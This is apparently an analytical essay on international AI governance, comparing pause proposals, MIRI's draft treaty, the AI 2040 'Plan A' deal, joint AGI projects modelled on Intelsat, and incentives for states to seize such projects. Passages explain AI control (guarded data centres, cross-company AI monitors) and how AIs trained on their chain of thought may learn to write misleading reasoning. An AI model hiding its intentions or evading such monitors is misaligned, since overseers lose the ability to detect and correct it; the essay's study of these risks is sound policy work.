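Some critics of a pause worry that it would last too long. One of them argued in 2023 that temporary bans often become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. If developers had to prove an AI system safe, they might fail for decades or centuries, because a system could hide its intentions. Governments might also keep extending the ban because they feared a sudden jump in capability when it ended. The critic estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite legal delay of more than ten years, during which people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

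The same critic thought that only oppressive enforcement could sustain a ban for more than a few decades. One estimate of the brain's computing power suggests that 10^24 operations could eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, and that much compute cost around $1 million in 2023. Better chips would lower the price. States might need a world government with the powers of a police state to stop everyone who could afford the training and to suppress the ideas that made it possible. Distrust and authoritarian habits could then outlast the ban.

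These worries partly conflict. If a ban needed a police state to survive, many governments would probably abandon the ban before creating one, so it would end too early rather than too late. The critic's scenario is most likely if governments stay frightened enough of AI to accept almost any measure against it.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They would limit abuse through shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They also intend the research ban to make mass surveillance unnecessary, since governments that watch several thousand specialists now may never have to watch everyone's computers.

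That answer depends on the research ban working. If someone published a cheap way to train a dangerous model, governments could not make people forget it. They would have to choose between the surveillance the critic fears and a treaty that no longer restrained anyone.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that they could end it early. The draft requires a review every three years. But the council can amend the treaty only by consensus, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt after most scientists were satisfied that it could end. A government that had fallen behind in AI might have good reason to do so, and its rival would then have to wait or withdraw from the treaty.

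### MIRI's doubts about its own treaty

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as necessary but admit that this "may not be practical". The two threats they single out are countries that never join and members that run secret projects. They say it is hard to predict how well the draft's inspections and penalties would prevent either. They think the draft would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but that advances in AI could make it less effective the longer governments wait.

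Leaders bound by the draft treaty might one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project builds superintelligence anyway against the risk of ending the treaty and losing control of a system they build themselves. A leader could decide to end the treaty without proof that another state had cheated. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is about to succeed in secret, and inspectors can never quite rule this out. After ten years, it would put the chance that this had happened at least once at about 40%, even if every member had complied throughout.

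## Plan A in AI 2040, and the case for halting first

MIRI's draft treaty would stop the development of more capable AI until researchers could show that continuing was safe. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed the pause Gan tested, would rather have governments continue development under supervision, largely because it doubts that any agreement would last long enough for a long halt. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

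### Supervised development by many companies

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new government chooses a strategy in 2029. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists five options: making a deal with China (Plan A), sabotaging rivals (Plan B), using America's lead to do extra safety work (Plan C), racing (Plan D) and a shutdown (Plan S).

Plan A begins with a freeze of about a year. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. By about 2035 the models match top human experts, and the governments stop there for roughly five years. They allow superintelligence in 2040, once researchers are very confident that they have solved alignment. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario,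 says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if this took until 2100, people should wait until then.

Plan A would therefore let many companies keep training their own models and selling access to them, rather than create a joint project. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. The deal would not create a single global regulator, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in their notes to a podcast about the plan.

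To make checking possible, chip makers would sell only to licensed buyers. Inspectors would use sales records to trace chips already sold, and the project estimates that they would find 98.5% of them. Companies would also have to publish nearly all their research, including training code and experimental results, but not the trained models. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author works for the AI evaluation group METR, argues that this would make rules much easier to enforce, because experts at rival companies could spot violations. It concedes that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

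The plan stops at expert level because it relies on a safety method called control, which means trying to make an AI harmless even if it is misaligned. Developers keep the AI in a guarded data centre whose outside connections are so slow that copying the model out would take decades. They also have other companies' AIs watch its work and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander thinks this could contain AIs as capable as the best human experts, but not a superintelligence. During the five-year pause, huge numbers of these expert-level AIs would work on alignment. If control failed at a lower level, the AI Futures Project would pause there instead.

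### Why not go slower?

Alexander's main reason is that the deal might fall apart. He cites the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear forces, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran deal, which "barely made it two years". The NPT has lasted much longer than either, but it exempts its most powerful members, which an AI deal between the United States and China could not do.

The second reason is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss. The project calculates that a government hiding that many would need more than a decade to build a decisive system. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese effort with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips keeps working but falls far behind the rest of the world's AI research, which uses the equivalent of about 100 million. Better chips and methods could also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university's computers.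 Alexander thinks preventing this entirely could require a general slowdown of economic progress or measures that seem authoritarian.

Each of these dangers gives the parties a deadline of a decade or two. Only the first depends on how long governments keep their promises, which one of the plan's authors has tried to estimate.

### A deal that is most fragile when new

Eli Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% chance that such a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with each outcome contributing about half of the risk. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If the yearly risk were constant, it would be between 8.3% and 9.7%, and the deal would have a 58% to 64% chance of failing within ten years.

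The project's own ten-year figure is lower, at roughly 48% according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If both figures describe the same deal, the yearly risk must fall over time. A deal that lasted five years would have only a 13% to 20% chance of failing in the next five, or about 3% to 4% a year.

The table uses the midpoint of Lifland's range, 37.5%. Its last column assumes that the lower risk in years six to ten continues indefinitely, which neither estimate establishes.

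| Years since signing | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 9% a year | Chance of survival if it falls to 3.6% after year five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 39% | 52% |
| 20 | 15% | 36% |
| 50 | 1% | 12% |

Even with the falling risk, Plan A's deal has only about an even chance of lasting the ten years it needs. A fifty-year halt would probably fail, but it would be about a dozen times more likely to succeed than if the risk stayed constant.

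The risk could fall as the parties get better at running the deal. Friedman points out that AI 2040 admits many of the necessary inspection systems do not exist yet, while its scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Mistakes and false alarms would be most common in those years.

The risk could also appear to fall even if no deal becomes safer. Suppose that half of deals are shaky, with a 20% yearly risk of failure, and half are sturdy, with a 1% risk. About 36% of them fail within five years and 49% within ten, very close to the two published estimates. The average yearly risk among surviving deals drops from 10.5% in the first year to about 3% after ten, because most of the shaky deals have failed by then. In that case, waiting would help governments find out which kind of deal they had signed, but it would not make a shaky deal sturdier.

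One reason to expect a shaky deal, according to Friedman, is that inspections can show whether a state is complying but cannot make it want to comply. The plan would give China access to American research and time to catch up, which might attract Beijing but would be hard for Washington to accept. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman also reports that the AI 2040 team's individual estimates of the plan's chance of happening range from only 3% to 15%.

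### What is left when a deal fails early

Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because of this risk of failure. He assumes the parties can't count on getting as much time as they want. However much time they get, he thinks they should let AI improve as long as they can be highly confident that it is safe. The better systems could help with alignment work, and researchers could run their experiments on AIs nearer to the level at which one might seize control.

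Suppose the deal collapses after three years. Under either plan, the world has then had three more years than a race would have allowed. Under Plan A, it has also had better AIs working on alignment and helping governments make decisions. Under Plan S, researchers have had only roughly the models they started with, so much less of that work is done when the race resumes.

His last premise is that better AI might help a deal survive, for instance by producing better inspection technology, so he guesses that a deal under Plan S would be more likely to fail. He isn't confident about this, because rapid progress could also unsettle the parties. He thinks an all-out race in capabilities would probably do a deal more harm than good.

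Lifland also concedes that Plan A has its own danger, because governments might misjudge an AI's safety and raise the ceiling too far. Whether the benefit outweighs that danger depends on how likely the deal is to fail. The following invented numbers for the overall risk of catastrophe illustrate this.

| Plan | If the deal lasts | If the deal fails early |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 40% |
| S | 10% | 50% |

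Plan A is worse if the deal lasts, because of the chance of a misjudgement, and better if the deal fails, because of the extra safety work. If the deal has a 20% chance of failing, the total risk is 20% under Plan A and 18% under Plan S. If it has a 40% chance, the totals are 25% and 26%. The two plans are equally risky when the chance of failure is one in three. Lifland's five-year estimate is slightly above that, so with these numbers a modestly lower estimate would reverse the choice.

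Lifland reaches a similar view without such a table. If the deal were very unlikely to fail, he would consider the plans close in value and Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want people to build superintelligence within perhaps 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

### The case for halting first

The version of Plan S that Lifland finds most attractive would halt progress for at least three to five years. Governments would then resume development much more slowly than under Plan A. Other supporters hope to gain more than 25 years.

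Advocates of halting first argue that a halt is easier to carry out because its rule is simple: nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Under Plan A, officials would have to judge the safety of one new model after another while companies kept developing more. Nobody yet knows how to write regulations that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones.

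A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how this could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a method for making its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Some academics suspect that the method has also made the model smarter, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the issue, European and American companies have copied the method. Later tests suggest that the method makes models more inclined to deceive people. The president would now have to threaten other leaders over a small rise in a technical score. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow improvements in methods by more than half.

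A halt's simplicity is an advantage in the early years, when Lifland estimates much of the risk would fall. It helps less later, because governments that want to resume development will have to make the same judgements about safety. As Lifland acknowledges, though, they would have had more time to prepare.

Some supporters of Plan S also think going closer to the dangerous level would weaken the deal. "No new training" is a line every government can recognise without negotiation. Once governments have approved several increases, the next one looks small, and a state that wants to go slightly further has precedents to cite. Supporters would also rather break the industry's momentum for several years, so that people come to see training a new AI as dangerous. They doubt Plan A's opening freeze of about one year would achieve this.

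They also disagree with Lifland about the value of the extra work. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, expects people who study alignment with the help of AIs to reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. Other critics think that today's AIs are poor at the kind of research that is the bottleneck for alignment, and that somewhat better AIs would be too. If the critics are right, Plan A would have produced little of value by the time the deal collapsed, despite the additional risk. Soares still thinks that an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that would frighten governments into switching to Plan S.

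Companies' past mistakes support some of this pessimism. Control depends partly on reading an AI's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. If developers reward or punish that text during training, the AI may learn to write what they want to read. Planned Obsolescence notes that several companies have accidentally trained AIs this way, though many say they want to avoid doing it too much. Under Plan A, dozens of companies would have to avoid such errors for years with far more capable systems.

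### Chips and banned methods as dry tinder

Lifland assumes that a race resuming after Plan A would be no more dangerous than one resuming after a halt. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes this. Under the plan, governments hold back new methods but let companies keep building data centres. Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

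If the deal then collapsed, AIs could use all those chips to improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next in an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase makes it 25 times faster and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's response window shrinks for the same reason, but over a much smaller range.

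Unused methods would add to the overhang. Companies would have to publish their discoveries, and governments would ban the ones they considered too dangerous. A state that broke the deal could look up the banned methods and apply all of them at once.

More countries and companies would also become able to do this. One commenter on the plan suggested that its collapse could leave dozens of laboratories near superintelligence, where previously there might have been one. Each would know that a rival might win within days, which would tempt it to move first even if it preferred the deal.

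So the yearly chance of failure may fall while the damage from a failure rises. In the example above, if the overhang raises the risk after an early failure of Plan A from 40% to 55%, and the chance of failure is 40%, the total risk is 31% under Plan A and 26% under Plan S. With that higher risk after failure, Plan A is worse than Plan S however likely the deal is to fail.

Forethought accepts that the overhang matters little to someone who thinks a race would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. It matters most to someone who expects a chip shortage to prevent an intelligence explosion, because on that view the deal could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

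### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A addresses this problem with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending encrypted permission to continue. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would withhold permission and destroy the data centres in Mongolia.

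Forethought doubts that this would work fast enough. Inspectors might take several days to confirm a violation, and the intelligence explosion might be over by then. A cheating state could copy its new model elsewhere before the bombs fell, or send troops to defend the site. It might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system.

Forethought worries more that the victim would choose not to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because it expects an attack in return. Under this deal, China would have to attack American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy Chinese ones. China would be certain to lose an enormous amount, while the danger from a superintelligence would still be disputed.

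China would also fall further behind the United States if each side destroyed the other's data centres. In the scenario's 2040, China has 20% of the world's working AI chips and the United States has 35%. Both keep other chips in storage as insurance, divided as they were before the deal, with 8% in China and 80% in the United States. Only the stored chips would be left, so China would go from having more than half of America's computing power to having a tenth of it.

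Destroying data centres alone would not be enough, because the scenario's factories and robots could soon replace them. The countries would also have to destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that governments could authorise highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could be ruinous. Friedman argues that a nervous government might seize or attack the data centres pre-emptively because they were so exposed.

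### Holding down the number of chips

Forethought's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal failed, far fewer chips would be available for an intelligence explosion. Governments could also change course later by building more chips if progress through better methods proved too dangerous, whereas few governments that had spent a decade building data centres would agree to tear them down.

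Plan A favours growth through chips over growth through new methods for two reasons. Very large models can reason in text that people can read, while more efficient designs may reason in a form that nobody understands. New methods also leak, and a secret project can copy a published method but not a data centre. Forethought agrees that these are serious drawbacks and is unsure which approach is safer. It leans towards starting with methods because that choice is easier to reverse.

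Another commenter on the announcement made the more drastic proposal that governments destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that print their finest circuits, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The commenter thought rebuilding all this and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive a failed deal. MIRI's researchers considered something similar and rejected it to keep the benefits of existing AI.

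Another commenter cited a Reuters report that supports the lower end of that range. A Chinese team that included former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, had completed a prototype by 2025. The Chinese government hoped the prototype would produce working chips by 2028, about nine years after the effort began.

In the discussion, the AI Futures Project saw the idea as a variant of Plan S that might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main concern was secret projects. Someone with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little under Plan A, because everyone else would have vastly more, but could become dominant in a world without a chip industry. By 2040, talks on restarting AI might have stalled while a secret project had improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold. It might then fully automate AI research within a few years, and superintelligence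 would probably follow within a few years of that.

The commenter thought this unlikely. A government frightened enough to destroy its own chip factories would probably not want a secret project, and spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding one. Hidden chips would also wear out in about five years, with no replacements. And a secret superintelligence would have few robots or data centres to take over, whereas there would be an enormous number of both under Plan A.

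## A single international AGI project, and what would hold it together

Plan A would leave AI development to many companies, while other proposals would give it to a joint project. Members would lose something by leaving such a project, but they could gain a great deal by seizing it.

### From MAGIC to an "Intelsat for AGI"

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one international body be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would forbid all other training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit as in MIRI's later draft treaty. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, MAGIC would do the dangerous research itself. It would first try to match the capabilities of existing AI with designs it could prove safe. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable systems. Otherwise, it would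 stop and wait for a breakthrough.

MAGIC would have one guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Each scientist would see only part of the work, face prison for revealing secrets, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. Most member states would have no access to the research but would receive its results, starting with narrow scientific tools for problems such as cancer, and later a share of the income from general-purpose systems. Hausenloy and colleagues, who set political feasibility aside, would have members deny AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules, so a state that withdrew would presumably lose access to them too.

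Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan that puts the ban first. Its first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the next phase, governments would create international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, including a joint laboratory called GUARD. Only then would scientists work towards powerful AI that people can control. A reader of the plan suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, which would give investors a reason to support it.

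Investment is central to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The paper includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after an organisation that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval for any training run outside it that used more than 10^27 operations.

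Members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries that obeyed the limits. The United States could decide most matters alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Without the six-founder rule, the United States might be able to decide even major matters alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty itself omits the six-founder rule.

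Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, treat a joint project as a possible exception to it. They ask, but do not answer, what conditions would make a secure, closely monitored AGI project safe to permit, and what the other parties could do if a party with sole control of development broke the deal.

Some newer proposals leave out the ban. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that cannot build the most advanced AI alone. In *Access is Not Safety* (2026), Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey develop the idea for Sweden, which could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers. They concede that Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power.

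Such a partnership would compete with other developers instead of replacing them, but it could affect a joint project by giving America's allies an alternative. Forethought suggests that these allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" to win better terms from Washington. Having that alternative would also make it easier for them to leave the joint project later.

### How a stake could bind a member

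A stake makes a member's future depend on the project. The member contributes money, chips or staff, and in return receives a share of the profits, votes on what the project does next, and use of the project's models. If it leaves, it loses some or all of these.

A member is bound by the return it still expects, not by the money it has already spent, which is gone whether it stays or leaves. Suppose a state has paid $100 billion for its share and expects $30 billion a year in profits and services for the next ten years. Leaving would cost it $300 billion, or only $30 billion if the agreement were due to expire in a year.

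The "Intelsat for AGI" draft has no withdrawal clause, but its other rules imply that a member would lose heavily if it left and resumed large training runs. Only members could buy advanced chips, and a country that broke the training limit would also lose access to the project's models and all AI-related trade. The United States would have different reasons to stay, since its partners would share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee deliveries of chips and chip-making machines.

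Votes protect the rest of the stake. A member without them has to trust the others to keep providing its share of the benefits, as Iran had to trust France over its share in Eurodif. Access to results is the easiest benefit for a host government to cut off. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European bodies access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and lifted the order on 1 July, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Under a similar order, a government that had joined a project mainly for access would lose most of the value of its stake in one day.

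### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

Intelsat is the best evidence that states will share a commercially and strategically important technology for decades. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but chose to share one because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. They received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data.

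Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

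Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited region four years later. The United States had won favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the US share of votes at 40%, took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, and created a procedure for members to set up separate systems.

Competition then made membership less valuable. Intelsat faced domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It could not charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when rivals forced down its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. Rich countries lost interest in it, and the end of the Cold War removed much of America's original motive for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

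The Intelsat organisation lasted 37 years, but its rule against separate systems lasted only nine. The end of the rule did little harm, because a country that launched its own satellites took some of Intelsat's customers but endangered nobody. Nine years of exclusivity might be far too short for a joint AI project.

Satellites were an easier case in other ways too. Intelsat could share its technical data freely because armed forces ran separate classified systems. An AGI project could not separate civilian from military knowledge as easily, since the same system could do both kinds of work. The United States also needed other countries' consent to use radio frequencies and build ground stations for as long as the satellite system operated. It now needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for AI chips, but Forethought points out that it could stop depending on them once it owns enough chips.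 Its allies could therefore have the least power over it when the project was nearly finished.

The promise to renegotiate was believable in 1964 because everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink. A lead in AI might grow instead. The "Intelsat for AGI" draft promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but by then the strongest member might not need anyone else's agreement.

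### When seizing the project pays

An example with invented numbers shows how a member's choice could change from year to year. Suppose a joint project needs ten years of cautious work to build a decisive system, one that would let its owner dominate everyone else. Sole control of that system is worth 100 units to a government. One member hosts some of the data centres and will receive a share s of the benefits when the project finishes. Each year, the project has a 5% chance of collapsing for reasons other than this member's choice, in which case the member gets nothing.

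The member could instead seize the equipment on its territory and finish alone. By rushing, it would need three months for every year of joint work that remained. In each of those months, the other members would have a 10% chance of stopping it, and if they did, it would lose 20 units in punishment. With L years left, its expected payoffs are

seize: 0.9^(3L) × 100 − (1 − 0.9^(3L)) × 20

stay: 0.95^L × s × 100

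The table assumes the member's share is 30%. The last column gives the smallest share that would make staying at least as good as seizing immediately.

| Years left | Chance a seizure succeeds | Payoff from seizing | Payoff from staying | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | −14.9 | 18.0 | None |
| 6 | 15% | −2.0 | 22.1 | None |
| 4 | 28% | 13.9 | 24.4 | 17% |
| 3 | 39% | 26.5 | 25.7 | 31% |
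| 2 | 53% | 43.8 | 27.1 | 49% |
| 1 | 73% | 67.5 | 28.5 | 71% |

As the project nears completion, each member gains more from staying because it is surer of getting its share. But the gain from seizing the system grows much faster, because the other members have less time to stop it. The temptation to seize it therefore peaks just before the system is ready. If the project then gives every member the finished system, the temptation falls because a seizure no longer brings a head start.

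The member might wait even after seizing became worth more than staying. With two years left, seizing immediately would be worth 43.8, but waiting a year and then seizing would be worth 0.95 × 67.5, or about 64. A patient cheat would therefore behave like a loyal member for nine years, and the others could learn very little from its good record.

Suspicion would make the danger of a seizure come earlier. If the member expected a rival to seize the project in the final year and leave the member with nothing, it would do better to seize the project a year before that. The rival could reason the same way, and each would keep choosing an earlier date until they reached the earliest one at which a seizure was worth attempting. In this example, that date is five years before completion, when seizing the project is worth 4.7 units.

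A larger share of the benefits would help only if it were large enough for the final year. Here that means 71%, which the project could not give to two members at once. If the others could respond faster, with a 30% chance of stopping a seizure each month, a member would need only 22%, and four equal partners could each have enough.

Fear of losing control has a similar effect. Suppose the member thinks that rushing to finish would carry a 30% risk of a catastrophe as bad as gaining control would be good, and that the joint project would avoid this risk. A 25% share would then be enough.

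The example also assumes that 30% of the benefits is worth 30% as much as all of them. Forethought argues that AGI could produce so much wealth that even a small fraction would be worth an enormous amount. If a government valued its 30% share at 80 units, it would expect 76 from staying in the final year and would have no reason to seize the project. Such a high valuation is plausible for medicine and income, but less so for security. A government that fears domination by a rival may care more about who controls the system than about how much it receives.

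### The day after a collapse

After either arrangement fails, each state has to work with whatever it still holds.

| | After a ban collapses | After a joint project collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers who have spent years in other work | Teams from several countries with recent experience |
| Methods | Those known before the ban, plus any leaks | The project's latest methods, at least in part |
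| Chips | Each state's own, perhaps ageing | Large modern clusters, mostly in the host countries |
| Models | Those trained before the ban | Perhaps a nearly finished system |

Having a copy of the model's parameters, or weights, could make the biggest difference. In the earlier example, a state with 100,000 seized chips needed 29 days to train the forbidden model from scratch. If the project had already done nine-tenths of the training and the state had a copy of the weights, it could finish in about three days. With the same copy, a state with 5,000 hidden chips would need 58 days instead of 19 months.

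A failed project would also leave its members less equal than a failed ban. Under a ban like MIRI's, each state keeps the chips it owns. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan would put half the project's computing power in the United States, and the other eight founders would host about 6% each on average. The company that built the system would probably be American too. If the project seemed to be failing, a smaller member would therefore have good reason to take its staff and secrets home early, which could speed up the collapse.

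MAGIC would leave less knowledge behind if it ended with its secrecy intact, because most member states would never have had its methods. But a scientist's promise not to join a rival project would do little to stop them once their own government wanted one. Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that safety research could be dangerous if it spread. A way to get the same ability from a smaller model, for example, might make the largest models much more powerful.

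If the project broke up, it might also leave useful safety research, and its former members would know more about one another's capabilities than they would after a ban. Neither would necessarily ease tensions between them. A government that knew its former partner was three days from finishing would have more reason to attack than one that believed everybody was years away.

### Safeguards against a seizure

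*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a central project prepare detailed plans for responding to theft of its model weights and to internal power grabs. The main proposals for a joint project would try to make both harder to carry out.

**Split custody of the weights.** In the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the project would encrypt its models and give each of the nine founders a part, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree. A thief would have to steal from several governments. But a model has to be unlocked while it runs or trains, and the country hosting the data centre could seize it then. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible". Splitting the weights also wouldn't stop a member from training a new model with the methods its staff had learned.

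**Spread sites.** If the project puts its data centres in several countries, no host can seize them all. But a host with half the chips would need only twice as long to finish, or 58 days instead of 29 in the example. Members could also split each training run across the sites, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say is increasingly practical across borders. However, the most common methods put a full copy of the model at every site, so custody of the model would no longer be split. MAGIC's single site in a small neutral country would keep the buildings out of a great power's control, but the host could not defend them against an attack by a great power.

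**Joint shutdown powers.** The leaders of all the founding members would have switches that could turn off the data centres, mainly to deter the United States from taking over. A host might find a way to disable the switches or copy the model out first. Founders could also use the switches as a weapon in other disputes. If each founder could act alone and had a 3% chance of doing so each year over an unrelated dispute, the chance of a shutdown would be 24% a year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut this to about 3%, but a founder that noticed a takeover would then have to persuade another before it was too late.

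*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in an AGI company, with legal protections to discourage the host government from seizing their shares. The host could still regulate the company or stop its work. Foreign shareholders would be reasonably safe if the host government wanted to keep attracting investment, but much less safe if it expected to become dominant through the company's next system.

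Members could agree to a fixed capability ceiling, well short of a decisive system. In the worked example, a project held six years short of completion would not be worth seizing, even for a member with no share in it. But if better methods halved the time needed to finish alone, from 18 months to nine, seizing it would become as tempting as seizing a project three years from completion had been before. The ceiling would also remove the largest part of the members' stake, leaving only future income from permitted models. Those that had invested most would probably press for a higher ceiling, and each increase would make a seizure more likely to succeed.
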